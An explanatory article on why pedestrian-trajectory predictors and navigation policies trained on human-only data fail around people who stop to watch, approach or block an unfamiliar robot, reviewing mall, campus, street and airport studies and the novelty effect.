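# When people stop to watch the robot: why navigation models trained on human pedestrians fail around an unfamiliar robot

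## How robots learn to move among people

Social robot navigation is the part of robotics concerned with moving a robot through a space where people are walking, such as a museum or a pavement, without collisions and without blocking anyone's way. Two early examples, the tour-guide robots RHINO, in Bonn, and MINERVA, in Washington, worked among museum visitors in the late 1990s. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software on both robots treated visitors as obstacles that move but do not respond. Newer robots often use models trained on examples of how people walk, and in many of those examples people meet only other people. Some people stop to watch an unfamiliar robot, walk up to it or stand in its way, and the usual training examples contain little or none of this behaviour.

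### A robot in a shopping-mall corridor

In *Towards a Socially Acceptable Collision Avoidance for a Mobile Robot*, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues (2014) sent a robot back and forth along a 20-metre stretch of mall corridor lined with restaurants and shops. The robot had a humanoid torso on a wheeled base, stood 120 cm tall and had a preferred speed of 0.7 m/s. Families, couples and sightseers walked past it, and 328 of them came within 5 metres during four hours of tests.

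Suppose one of these visitors is walking towards the robot on a line that will take her past it with room to spare. She has kept a steady pace for several seconds and nothing blocks her way. She slows down a few metres before reaching the robot, then turns and stops to look at it. She is now an onlooker, a person who slows, stops or approaches out of interest in the robot, and she is standing where the robot's software had forecast empty floor.

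Shiomi and colleagues left people who approach the robot on purpose out of their model. They argued that such people have obviously noticed the robot and so probably won't do anything dangerous. That seems a little too optimistic, and they do not rely on it entirely. Their reasons for adding a backup safety check include "possibly dangerous curiosity driven approaches to the robot".

### Forecasting where people will walk

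The first learned part of such a robot is the trajectory predictor, a model that forecasts where each person nearby will walk in the next few seconds. It takes each person's recent positions, sometimes with extras such as body orientation, and outputs one future path or several plausible ones. Predictors usually use 3.2 seconds of observed movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds, as *GraphTCN* (2020) does. At 2.5 positions per second, that means eight input positions and twelve predicted ones.

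Researchers train a prediction model on recordings of people walking. They cut the recordings into pieces of twenty positions, feed the first eight to the model, and adjust its parameters to bring its forecast closer to the twelve that followed. Nobody has to label the data, because the recordings already contain the correct answers. The most common recordings are the ETH/UCY set, filmed by elevated cameras in five outdoor scenes. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) puts the set at 54.5 minutes and 2,206 pedestrians. In the standard test, researchers train the model on four scenes and measure its errors on the fifth.

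*PeRoI* (2025), which presents a dataset of pedestrians meeting robots, notes that no robot drives through the ETH recordings. ETH is therefore human-only data, meaning recordings or simulations of pedestrians in which no robot influences how people move. The *PeRoI* dataset is robot-encounter data, in which the pedestrians can see a robot and react to it.

A predictor trained on human-only data mostly learns regularities. People who have walked straight for three seconds tend to keep walking straight, so that is the natural forecast for the visitor in the corridor. Abrupt changes are hard to forecast even when no robot is present. In *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026) report that when a pedestrian in the ETH/UCY scenes turned sharply, their model predicted the initial direction correctly but then predicted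 too gentle a curve.

### Choosing the robot's next movement

The second part is the navigation policy, the rule that turns what the robot observes into its next movement. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but many now train it using imitation learning, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence.

In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce what a demonstrator, either a person or another program, did in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the policy controls a robot through many trial runs, and training shifts it towards movements that bring a higher numerical reward. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used both methods, training a policy first on 3,000 demonstration runs by a hand-written program and then through 10,000 runs of reinforcement learning in a simulator. In the simulator, people start on a circle with a 4-metre radius and cross to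 the opposite side. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, a penalty of 0.25 for a collision, and a penalty of up to 0.1 for coming within 20 cm of someone, depending on how close it came.

Chen and colleagues' robot chooses among 80 movements at each step, combining 5 speeds with 16 headings. A neural network estimates the future reward each movement would lead to, and the robot takes the movement with the highest sum of immediate and estimated future reward. To compare movements this way, it needs to know where everyone will be a moment later. The simulator provides those positions during training. For a real robot, they suggest using a trajectory predictor, so a wrong forecast directly affects the choice of movement.

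Mavrogiannis and colleagues divide navigation systems by how they connect prediction to planning. A decoupled system first forecasts how people will move and then plans the robot's path around them, ignoring how they will respond to the robot. In a coupled system, the forecast for each person depends on the movement the robot is considering. Coupling is more realistic, but it needs a model of how people respond to robots, and recordings of people moving among other people cannot provide one.

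Recordings are also limited for training a policy because the people in them cannot react to the robot. If the robot cuts across someone's path in a replayed video, that person walks on as before. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation* (Sigal, Lin and Moon, 2023) gives this as a reason to train in simulators where people do respond. These simulators need a rule for how the simulated people walk, and developers usually choose one of two.

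### Two rules for simulated people

The older rule is the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár introduced in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. A pedestrian moves as if a force were pulling her towards her goal while others pushed her away from people and walls. The forces are not physical; they stand for her motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. Leaving out walls, the simplest version, which Shiomi and colleagues set out in an appendix, is

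$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0 - v_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} A\, e^{-d_{ij}/B}\, n_{ij}$$

The left side is the acceleration of pedestrian *i*. The first term on the right is the pull that brings her current velocity *v* closer to *v⁰*, the velocity at which she would like to walk towards her goal, and τ sets how quickly this happens. The second term adds up the pushes from everyone else. Each push points away from the other person (the direction *n*), has maximum strength *A*, and fades with the distance *d* at a rate set by *B*.

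Under this formula, an onlooker cannot stay still unless someone sets her preferred speed to zero by hand. Helbing and Molnár's simulations used a τ of 0.5 seconds and an average preferred speed of 1.34 m/s. With those values, a pedestrian who is standing still with nobody near her starts accelerating at 1.34 / 0.5 = 2.68 m/s² and reaches about 86% of her preferred speed after one second.

Helbing and Molnár's original social force model could represent a person who stops to watch a robot. It included an attraction term for friends, street artists and window displays, and this term weakens over time as interest declines. A robot would fit that list well, but Helbing and Molnár left the term out of their own simulations for simplicity. They also meant the model for situations that pedestrians are used to, in which reactions are close to automatic, and suggested other kinds of model for new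 situations.

Fitting the formula to a particular robot does not restore the attraction. Shiomi and colleagues had 14 people walk towards their robot nine times each, and used the tracks to estimate *A* and *B* in a refined version of the model. The push from the robot had a lower maximum than the push between two people but reached further, and the two were about equal at typical distances. The participants were told to walk to a goal behind the robot, so they had little reason to stop and look, and the fitted term can only describe how strongly people keep away.

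The other common rule is ORCA, short for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (Conroy, Bareiss and colleagues, 2014) explains it for a pair of robots. Each robot works out which relative velocities would lead to a collision within a set time. If their current relative velocity is one of these, each robot finds the smallest change that would avoid the collision and makes half of it, assuming the other will make the other half. For example, if the pair needs a change of 0.4 m/s, each robot contributes 0.2 m/s.

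If the other party doesn't adjust its velocity, the robot's first correction leaves it 0.2 m/s short. Each time it recalculates, it makes half of the remaining correction, so the shortfall drops to 0.1 m/s and then 0.05 m/s. Conroy and colleagues conclude that slightly overestimating the robots' size is enough to prevent most collisions in such cases. Their two small helicopters never collided, even when the human pilots tried to make them collide.

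A robot seems to have less room for error in crowds. Chen and colleagues put an ORCA-driven robot among simulated people who also followed ORCA, and it reached its goal in 99% of runs. When they made the robot invisible to the others, so that nobody avoided it, the success rate fell to 43%. The comparison is imperfect because they gave the robot an extra 10 cm of safety margin only when it was visible, but they attribute the failures to ORCA's assumption that others will share the work of avoiding collisions, which no longer held.

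*AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) expresses that assumption as a number between 0 and 1, the share of the avoiding that the other party does. ORCA fixes this share at 0.5, but with real people the robot does not know the value. An onlooker who changes course to walk up to the robot arguably falls outside the range, because 0 already stands for someone who ignores the robot and carries on.

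Simulation studies call people reactive if they take the robot into account when avoiding collisions, and non-reactive if they ignore it. Some researchers deliberately train robots with non-reactive people. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) does this, but acknowledges that the assumption that people ignore the robot does not hold. The term "reactive" covers only helping to avoid a collision, not curiosity about the robot.

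### How researchers score predictors and policies

Researchers score a predictor by displacement error, the distance between a person's forecast position and the actual one. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all steps of the forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the error at the last step. If a forecast of three steps is off by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres, the ADE is 0.5 m and the FDE is 0.9 m. Al-Tawil and colleagues report an ADE of 0.29 m and an FDE of 0.51 m for their own model, averaged over the five ETH/UCY scenes. When a predictor outputs several paths per person, researchers often score only the closest one, which makes the predictor look more accurate than it is.

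Averages of this kind can hide a large error for a single onlooker. If a predictor is off by 0.3 m for each of nineteen people who walk past, and by 3 m for one who stops, the ADE over all twenty is only about 0.44 m.

The usual scores for a policy are success rate and collision rate. Suppose a robot reaches its goal without touching anyone in 92 of 100 runs, hits someone in 5, and runs out of time in 3. Its success rate is 92%, its collision rate 5% and its timeout rate 3%. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) defines collision rate this way, as the share of runs with a collision. The community guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) use the average number of collisions per run, so if one of the five runs had three collisions instead of one, the rate would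 be 0.07 rather than 0.05. Neither score measures whether the robot reached its goal by making everybody step aside.

### When use differs from training

All of these scores come from a particular set of recordings or simulated crowds, and they apply to a real corridor only to the extent that it resembles that set. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. An input or situation is out of distribution if it was absent from the training data or very rare in it.

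The shift can take two forms. Here *x* is the situation as the model receives it, such as everyone's positions over the last 3.2 seconds, and *y* is what people do next. Training data reflect how often each situation occurs, *p(x)*, and what people tend to do in it, *p(y | x)*, and either of these can change without the other.

A change in *p(x)*, called covariate shift, means that different situations occur, while people in any given situation behave as before. Sigal and colleagues took policies trained in the small circle with five simulated people and tested them in larger spaces and denser crowds, and every policy's success rate fell significantly. These tests mostly changed the situation, although they also included some people who followed the social force model instead of ORCA. Al-Tawil and colleagues point out that the input data can also differ, because researchers often train predictors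 on clean, smoothed positions, while a robot's own camera delivers jittery ones with gaps.

A change in *p(y | x)*, or concept shift, means that the situation looks the same and people do something different in it. The invisible robot is a good illustration. The simulated people started on the same kind of circle and had the same kind of goals in both conditions, but they had stopped making room. (ORCA is not a learned policy, so this shows the mechanism and not a failure of learning.)

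The onlooker problem mainly takes this second form. Human-only training data already includes stationary people. *GraphTCN* lists standing among the behaviours in ETH/UCY, and *Situation-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with Spatio-Temporal Attention Model* (2019) mentions standing groups and people turning in at a shop entrance. Those people stopped to talk or to shop. The visitor in the corridor has walked the same straight track as thousands of recorded pedestrians who kept going, but she stops because of a robot, and the recordings contain no robot.

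How familiar a situation is to a model depends on what input the model receives. If a predictor uses only people's tracks, the input is familiar but people's response to the robot is not. Some predictors also use the robot's own path, as the one in *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) does with data that a robot collected on a university campus. For these models, the input is also partly unfamiliar when the robot is of a new type or has a ring of spectators around it. The difference matters because a robot can in principle detect an unfamiliar input immediately, but it can detect a changed response to a familiar input only after the person has done something unexpected.

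The change may not be permanent either. Part of it may be a novelty effect, in which people behave differently because the robot is unfamiliar, and this effect is expected to weaken as they see more of the robot.

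## What people do when they meet an unfamiliar robot

The share of passers-by who stop for a robot varies widely. In one shopping mall, about half of them stopped. In central Seoul, researchers who spent a week walking alongside delivery robots saw almost nobody stop. Both findings are credible because the robots had different purposes and the people weren't equally rushed. Some of the variation between studies also comes from how researchers count.

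### Four responses in a shopping mall

Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues made the fullest count of people's reactions to a robot in *A Framework with a Pedestrian Simulator for Deploying Robots* (2011), three years before they published their corridor tests. A robot roamed 144 m² of a mall corridor and told people about the shops if they walked up and stopped to talk. A tracking system recorded the paths of 266 pedestrians in one hour, and two people independently sorted the paths into four types.

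| Type | People | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached and stopped | 70 | 26% | Walked up to the robot to talk, stopping 0.89 m away on average |
| Stopped to observe | 69 | 26% | Watched from further off, 2.38 m away on average |
| Slowed down | 11 | 4% | Kept their course but passed at 62% of normal speed |
| Only avoided collision | 116 | 44% | Neither turned towards the robot nor slowed down |

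The first three types are all onlookers, and together they make up 150 people, or 56% of those tracked.

The two coders agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.709 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of their disagreements were probably about whether a person had stopped to talk or to watch. People who came to talk all stopped at about the same distance from the robot, with a standard deviation of 0.23 m, but the watchers' distances varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.19 m. A watcher one standard deviation closer than average stood 1.19 m from the robot, about where conversations took place.

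The 116 people in the "only avoided collision" type probably include many who would have walked the same line through an empty corridor. There was no separate type for people who simply walked past, and every path fell into one of the four types.

The larger caveat is that this robot's job was to talk to shoppers, so the 70 people who walked up to it may have wanted information rather than been drawn by its novelty. The 69 who stopped further away are harder to explain this way, since they watched and did not talk. Excluding the 70, 80 of the remaining 196 people (41%) still slowed down or stopped. But a robot talking to a shopper attracts more attention than one driving past, so even 41% is probably too high for a robot on its way somewhere else.

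### The motion rules fitted to each type

Shiomi and colleagues wanted to put these people into a simulator, so they wrote a simple rule for each type. The rules for onlookers work by changing *v⁰*, the preferred velocity in the social force model. For a person who approaches and stops, the rule is

$$v_i^0 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d_{i,r} \le D_{\text{stop}} \\ v_i^{\text{robot}} & \text{if } D_{\text{stop}} < d_{i,r} \le D_{\text{notice}} \text{ and } |\theta_{i,r}| < 90^\circ \\ v_i^{\text{goal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

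Here *d* is the distance between the person and the robot, and *θ* is the angle between the direction she faces and the direction to the robot. The velocity *v*^goal points to her original destination, while *v*^robot has the same speed but points at the robot. Once the robot is within 10 m and in front of her, she walks towards it at her ordinary pace and stops 0.89 m away. The pushes from other pedestrians still apply, so she walks around anyone in between.

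Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, the average in the simulations, toward a robot standing still 10 m ahead. If nobody is in her way, she walks 9.1 m and stops in front of it after about 6.5 seconds.

People who stop to observe follow the same rule but stop 2.38 m from the robot. For people who slow down, the rule multiplies their preferred velocity by 0.62 within 4 m of it, so 1.4 m/s becomes 0.87 m/s. People who only avoid collisions follow the ordinary social force model, with a separately calibrated repulsive force from the robot.

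These rules are crude. Shiomi and colleagues took the stopping distances from the recorded paths, but the 10 m at which people notice the robot is just the visibility range of their pedestrian model. Simulated people of the same type all stop at the same distance, although the real watchers were widely scattered. The rules also set no limit on how long a person stays. She resumes walking only after the robot has moved behind her or out of range, so she would stand in front of a stationary robot forever.

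A robot also cannot use the rules to identify which type of person is approaching. The simulator assigns types in the proportions observed in the mall, and a simulated person's type cannot be inferred from how she walked earlier. This is adequate for testing a robot against a mixed crowd, but not for forecasting what a particular stranger will do.

The simulator predicted the robot's safety reasonably well. Shiomi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at each of five crowd densities, and the robot caused no collisions at densities up to 0.03 people per square metre. They then sent the robot through a real mall corridor at similar densities, where 160 people walked within 5 m of it. Coders judged none of these encounters unsafe, meaning that nobody had to change direction quickly to avoid a collision.

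However, the robot was much slower in the mall than in simulation. An efficiency score of 100% means a straight run at the robot's preferred speed. At the lowest density, the robot scored 79% in simulation and 59% in the mall, so a trip predicted to take about 1.3 times the ideal time took about 1.7 times. Shiomi and colleagues suggest that real people behave in more complex ways than rules based on averages allow for.

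### Fewer people approached on a campus

*PeRoI* reports far less interest in robots. A University of Bonn team fixed a camera high above two outdoor sites, one a pathway between office buildings and the other an open plaza on a university campus. They recorded pedestrians during busy working hours over two weeks, sometimes with no robot present, sometimes with a parked robot and sometimes with a moving one.

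The researchers parked three robots at the sites: the Toyota HSR, a wheeled robot with an arm, meant for social settings; the Unitree Go1, which walks on four legs; and the Neobotix MPO700, an industrial wheeled base. Only the Go1 also moved, with an operator steering it along a set path. Of the 18,669 tracks, 15,461 have no robot, 2,948 have a parked robot and 260 have a moving one.

*PeRoI* labels each track by hand as attraction, avoidance or neutrality. Attraction means the person approached the robot or turned towards it, avoidance means they left their expected path to keep their distance, and neutrality means their path and speed hardly changed. *PeRoI* publishes percentages only for attraction and avoidance, so the last column below is the remainder.

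| Robot | Tracks recorded | Attraction | Avoidance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO700, parked | 837 | 1.6% | 34.0% | 64.4% |
| HSR, parked | 1,090 | 4.4% | 27.2% | 68.4% |
| Go1, parked | 1,021 | 7.8% | 26.4% | 65.8% |
| Go1, moving | 260 | 8.0% | 26.1% | 65.9% |

*PeRoI* describes these percentages in one place as shares of the pedestrians who interacted with the robot, and in another as shares of pedestrians. The base must include neutral people, because attraction and avoidance add up to only about a third. If it included only people who reacted, the two would add up to about 100%.

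The percentages are also not quite based on every recorded track. The attraction figure for the moving Go1 is 7.96%, which no whole number of people out of 260 gives, since 20 would be 7.7% and 21 would be 8.1%. A count of 18 out of 226 would fit. *PeRoI* also counts 3,071 tracks as influenced by a robot but recorded 3,208 with a robot present, so 137 are missing from the count. For practical purposes, the percentages are shares of nearly all the tracks recorded with that robot.

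These figures are shares of tracks, not people, because anyone who leaves the scene and comes back gets a new number. Most of the pedestrians were students and staff, so someone who crossed the plaza every day for two weeks could appear many times, and the robot may have become familiar to them by the later crossings.

*PeRoI* correctly notes that the moving robot attracted the highest share of people, but its lead over the parked Go1 is only 0.14 percentage points, less than the 0.4 points that one person in 260 represents. With so few tracks, the true rate for the moving robot could plausibly be from about 5% to 11%. The data therefore can't show whether movement makes this robot more or less attractive, which matters for navigation because the robot will be moving.

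### The tracks that the filters removed

*PeRoI* also cleaned the tracks before publishing them, which probably removed some onlookers. It deleted "looped or stationary patterns", such as lingering or circling, on the grounds that these do not reflect movement towards a goal. But people also make these patterns when they stop for a minute to watch a robot or walk around it to see the other side. The people labelled as attracted are therefore mostly those who made a detour to the robot and then carried on.

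Two other filters could have a similar effect. One removed tracks shorter than 3.5 m, which may include those of people who came out of a building, saw the robot and stopped. The other removed anyone who ever moved faster than 2.7 m/s, to exclude runners and cyclists, but it would also exclude a child who runs up to a robot.

The filters also complicate *PeRoI*'s comparison with ETH. Walking speeds in *PeRoI* cluster around 1.5 m/s, whereas many people in ETH are standing or barely moving. *PeRoI* takes this as a sign that its pedestrians walked steadily and loitered less, even near a robot, and suggests that the layout of the sites encouraged it. The layout may have had this effect, but removing stationary people from the dataset would produce the same pattern whatever the layout.

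*PeRoI* does not report how many tracks each filter removed, so we can't calculate a corrected rate. About 80 of the 1,021 people near the parked Go1 counted as attracted. For the corrected rate to match the mall, where 52% of people stopped, the filters would have had to remove about 950 onlookers, nearly as many people as they kept. So the filters probably make the published rates too low, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

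### Why the rates differ so much

The robot's purpose probably explains more. People had to walk up to the mall robot to use its service, but the robots in *PeRoI* offered none, so people had little reason to approach them unless they were curious.

A robot's behaviour can also draw people in. ATR's *Dataset*, from the Japanese institute where Shiomi and colleagues worked, contains tracks of visitors to a shopping centre in Osaka under two conditions. In one, the robot stayed in the middle of a hall and spoke only when someone started an interaction. In the other, it drove towards any visitor who entered and began talking from 2 m away. Some people who were walking elsewhere started a conversation only because the robot approached them. Others changed course towards it on their own.

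The ATR set has 63 tracks of people who meant to interact with the robot and 67 of people who did not. The researchers were collecting examples of both kinds, and nothing suggests that they sampled visitors in proportion, so the 48% who meant to interact shouldn't be taken as the rate of interest among visitors. The tracks are only ten seconds long and end when the person gets closest to the robot or starts talking, so they show how people arrive but not how long they stay or how they leave.

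Shape also matters. *PeRoI* is the best evidence for this because the same team applied the same labels to all three robots. The parked Go1 attracted nearly five times the share of people that the industrial base did. With about 80 people in one group and 13 in the other, the difference is too big to be chance, although the robots may not have stood in equally busy spots. A likely reason is that the Go1 looks like a pet. *Non-verbal Interaction and Interface with a Quadruped Robot* (2024), which used a version of the same robot, describes it as resembling a small dog and seeming "unthreatening and adorable".

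This might not carry over to other four-legged robots. *Safe Spot* (2024) reviews earlier work based on media coverage and online discussion, which found that people admire such robots as technical marvels but also associate them with "killing robots". The paper reports that there was still little evidence about how people feel when they are near one.

A person accompanying the robot may change how close people are willing to come. In *Look to my Lead*, Chonkar, Hemkumar and colleagues had 26 recruits walk past a Boston Dynamics Spot, a larger four-legged robot, in a laboratory hallway. Each recruit passed it five times. The robot always drove itself, either alone or with a researcher who, for example, held it by a leash or a guide-dog harness. When the recruits ranked the five versions at the end, they were most comfortable getting close to the robot on the leash or in the harness. The questionnaires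 after each pass showed few significant differences. The recruits had also been told to walk to the other end of the hallway, so the experiment can't show whether a leash makes people stop.

### Hurry, and robots that nobody notices

The place may matter as much as the robot. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul, following commercial delivery robots on foot throughout the working day. The first district, in the centre, has about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. Most people there walked fast and looked straight ahead, often while talking on the phone. Almost no one stopped or showed interest in the robots, which were about knee-high, and people often nearly walked into them.

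The second district is a newer area of offices and housing on the edge of the city, where people strolled in small groups or walked their dogs. Cheon and Shin found that it was "not uncommon" there for people to stop and watch a robot go by. The robots were about the same height in both districts, and both services had been running for more than a year. Cheon and Shin chose them partly for that reason, to avoid novelty effects. The comparison is imperfect because different companies ran the robots in each district, but the obvious explanation for the difference is how much of a hurry people were in.

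People's reactions also varied with the time of day. Office workers on their way to lunch tended to ignore the robots or complain that they were in the way. On the way back, some of them patted the robots. In the afternoon, children coming home from school waved at the robots, and the adults with them suggested taking pictures. A robot company that tested its navigation only at noon would get a misleading idea of how people behave later in the day.

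Cheon and Shin don't give counts, because their paper is mainly about the method of walking with robots. They use phrases such as "almost no one" and "not uncommon" instead. But people in the quieter district were stopping after a year of daily service, so novelty can't explain all of the stopping.

But people can also ignore a robot they have probably never seen before. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a robot about the size of a typical delivery robot and put an "on delivery" sign on it. Over nine days at three locations, they staged situations in which it got stuck in front of a confusing obstacle. When it was stuck, a pair of lenses flipped open so that curious people could bend down, look inside and find out what the problem was.

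In the first days, most people walked past without paying much attention. Yu and colleagues then added a flagpole that waved and pointed at people. This did not significantly increase engagement, so they also tried a two-note beep. The sign may have discouraged people from engaging, since they have little reason to stop for a delivery robot that seems to be doing its job. A new robot does not automatically attract a crowd, even when its designers want it to.

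### Crowds around humanoid robots

Humanoid robots seem to draw crowds, at least in news reports. The Straits Times' *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over sceptical New Yorkers* describes a robot called Futurist walking down Fifth Avenue and drawing dozens of spectators from the lunchtime crowd, many of them filming. CBS News' *Video shows humanoid AI robot roaming NYC streets* also reports that Manhattan pedestrians stopped when they saw it, and that one of them called it scary.

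The same company's humanoid drew less interest in a Brooklyn park. According to Mint's *AI robot that could become your child’s babysitter spotted mingling with people*, which relays a New York Post report, many people appeared unfazed, though about a dozen women posed with the robot for a photo. Given what happened in Seoul, one might have expected more people to watch in a park than on a shopping street.

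These reports are weak evidence for how often people stop. The company was showing off a product, and in the park its chief technology officer was operating the robot by remote control. Reporters also have no reason to count the people who walk past. A few dozen spectators could easily be a small minority of the people on Fifth Avenue at lunchtime.

For a robot that has to get through, however, the number of people standing around it matters more than the share who stop. Suppose 3,000 people an hour walk past a robot and only 2% of them stop, for one minute each. That makes 60 onlookers an hour, so on average one is standing near the robot at any moment. If they each stay for five minutes because other people are watching too, the average rises to five. Even a rate as low as those in *PeRoI* therefore makes onlookers a normal part of the robot's surroundings on a busy street.

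### Blocking, touching and testing the robot

Some people do more than watch. Shiomi and colleagues report that people had surrounded their robots or deliberately blocked them by standing in front of them continuously. Their example shows an adult, but they don't say how often this happened. None of their four types covers blocking, so they probably counted anyone who did it during the recorded hour among the 70 who approached and stopped.

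Steering away from a person may not stop them from approaching the robot. During a later trial in the mall, one man in a group noticed the robot and suddenly turned to approach it. He kept coming after the robot changed direction to avoid him, though it still got past him safely. The fitted rule for approaching can reproduce this because the simulated person heads for the robot's current position. If the robot moves aside but stays in front of her, she turns to follow it.

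People also touch robots in ways they would not touch a stranger. Cheon and Shin saw pedestrians fiddling with the robots' antennas, and people waiting for food outside restaurants opened the lids of parked delivery robots to look inside. Nobody seemed to consider this rude. The repulsive force in the social force model represents people keeping their distance, but a robot can't count on them to do that.

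These studies contain little evidence on children. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) mentions that early observers of public robots saw children discover that they could play with a robot's sensors. If a robot stops whenever someone steps in front of it, children can make a game of stopping it, so the robot's own safety behaviour can be what keeps them there. *PeRoI* provides little evidence on this because it observed mostly students and staff and excluded anyone who ran.

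Adults experiment too, sometimes from a distance. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) describes an audience that stood well back and kept watching as an instructor and then other visitors interacted with a robot. Some copied the movements of the person whose turn it was, and when the robot did not respond to that person, they seemed to try variations of their own. The authors suggest that some of these people wanted to take part but were too shy to step forward. Such a person may stay at the edge for several minutes and then walk up to the robot.

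Others approach to help. Yu and colleagues cite earlier field observations in which pedestrians cleared obstacles from around robots that could not move, or pushed delivery robots struggling in heavy snow. A helper walks straight up to the robot and stands next to it, just as someone trying to block it would.

### When the robot makes people stop

People may also stop because they cannot tell what the robot is about to do. Brown and colleagues filmed two cleaning robots at a large European airport for six hours and analysed short clips. In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child. All four stop too, and nobody moves for a few seconds. When they start to walk around the robot, it sets off into the path of the mother and child. She has to pull the child along to get past in time, and the couple turn round and stare.

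In another clip, a robot drives toward a gap between the first and second person in a café queue. The two people move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles from side to side while everyone in the queue looks at it. The second person makes even more room. The robot then turns and goes around the queue on the far side, where the third person has to get out of its way.

Brown and colleagues picked these clips because they showed problems clearly, so the clips can't be used to estimate how common such stops are. *Robots Among Us*, which includes observations of sidewalk delivery robots at two locations, reports similar behaviour. The robots stopped often, and people were both confused by and curious about their movements. Most people responded by walking around the robots or changing direction.

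The people in the airport clips stopped and stared, but most of them, at least at first, were waiting to see what the robot would do before they moved. A system that records only positions would have trouble telling them from the onlookers in the mall, and the robot should respond to the two groups differently. Someone who is waiting for the robot to go will probably walk on once it clearly yields or leaves, while someone who has stopped to watch may stay or follow it.

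## How the novelty effect changes with familiarity

Some people who stop to watch a robot the first time they see it will walk past it a few days later. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this early, temporary response a novelty effect. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), which describes a robot that served coffee in a university department's common room for six weeks, defines it as initial excitement that fades after a while. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) says the newness depends on the perception of the person who meets the robot, and that the effect can help or harm the interaction.

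The broader definition suits pedestrians better, because unfamiliarity can also make people keep their distance. On the Bonn campus, far more people avoided the robots than approached them. If both responses fade, regular passers-by will stop less often and walk closer to the robot.

*An extended framework* also defines an interaction as long-term once the novelty effect has faded. By that standard, six weeks could be long-term for a coffee robot whose customers come every day, but short-term for a robot that people pass once a month.

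### Noise, or a response worth studying

Many researchers have treated the novelty effect as noise because first reactions obscure how people will treat a robot in ordinary use. In *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, the philosopher Smedegaard (2022) cites typical advice from 2005 to let participants interact with the robot a little before collecting data.

Smedegaard thinks this discards something important. She argues that social robots seem both living and non-living, so people who meet one have to rethink a basic distinction. Staring or backing away may be a visible sign of this rethinking, and some of the interpretations people settle on at this stage may last. Her earlier paper, *Reframing the Role of Novelty within Social HRI* (2019), summarizes her position in its subtitle, "from Noise to Information". She notes that, as far as she knew in 2022, nobody had published a review that set out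 to classify novelty effects across the field.

Her argument is about robots that seem like social partners, and it is less convincing for a knee-high delivery robot. But she also points out that people constantly use cups and chairs they have never used before without behaving any differently, and that novelty affects them only when something interrupts their routine. This may be why most people walked past Yu and colleagues' delivery robot in its first days. It was new to them but apparently didn't strike them as strange.

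Whether a navigation engineer should wait for the novelty effect to fade depends on whether the same people will pass the robot again.

### The same people and the same robot

The most detailed measurements of people getting used to a robot concern distance. In *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007), twelve university staff and students spent eight sessions of about an hour each with a robot over five weeks, in a house the University of Hertfordshire uses for such trials. In the first, second and last sessions, the robot drove towards the participant, who pressed a button when it had come close enough. In the other sessions, participants played a game and watched television with the robot, and talked while it moved around the room.

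The average preferred distance was 565 mm in the first week, 570 mm in the second and 514 mm in the fifth. So after a month the participants let the robot come about 5 cm closer. The result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.066), which is unsurprising with twelve people.

The robot's appearance also seemed to matter less to participants over time. In the first week, the full group of 33 let a mechanical-looking robot come significantly closer than a humanoid one. Koay and colleagues report that this difference faded among the twelve who continued. That is weak evidence, however, because only six of the twelve had a humanoid robot, and the difference within this smaller group was just short of significant even in the first week.

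In a later six-week trial in the same house, seven people, most of them retired, met a robot about once a week. Most of the change in how close they let it come happened between the first and second sessions, whereas Koay and colleagues had found no change at that point. The four people who began in the small kitchen let the robot come about 10 cm closer the second time, and the three who began in the living room only about 3 cm. This suggests that they were partly getting used to the experiment rather than to the robot.

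Changes of this size hardly matter to a trajectory predictor, because Al-Tawil and colleagues' average error was already several times larger with no robot in the scene. A person who stops to watch can cause a much larger prediction error, so it is more important to measure how the rate of stopping changes over time, but there is much less evidence about this.

The closest evidence comes from people working beside a robot. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) reports that after about 30 minutes of sharing a workspace with a robot, newcomers stalled less and more often moved at the same time as the robot. Stalling to see what a robot will do next resembles what the passengers did in the airport clips. But the study's participants had a task to finish and couldn't ignore the robot, so a pedestrian who sees one for ten seconds a day might take much longer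 to get used to it.

*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) found that people's comfort ratings did not rise over successive trials with a robot moving at the same speed. In 160 trials, 32 volunteers walked towards an oncoming robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide, an average of five times each. The robot drove at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, and participants rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

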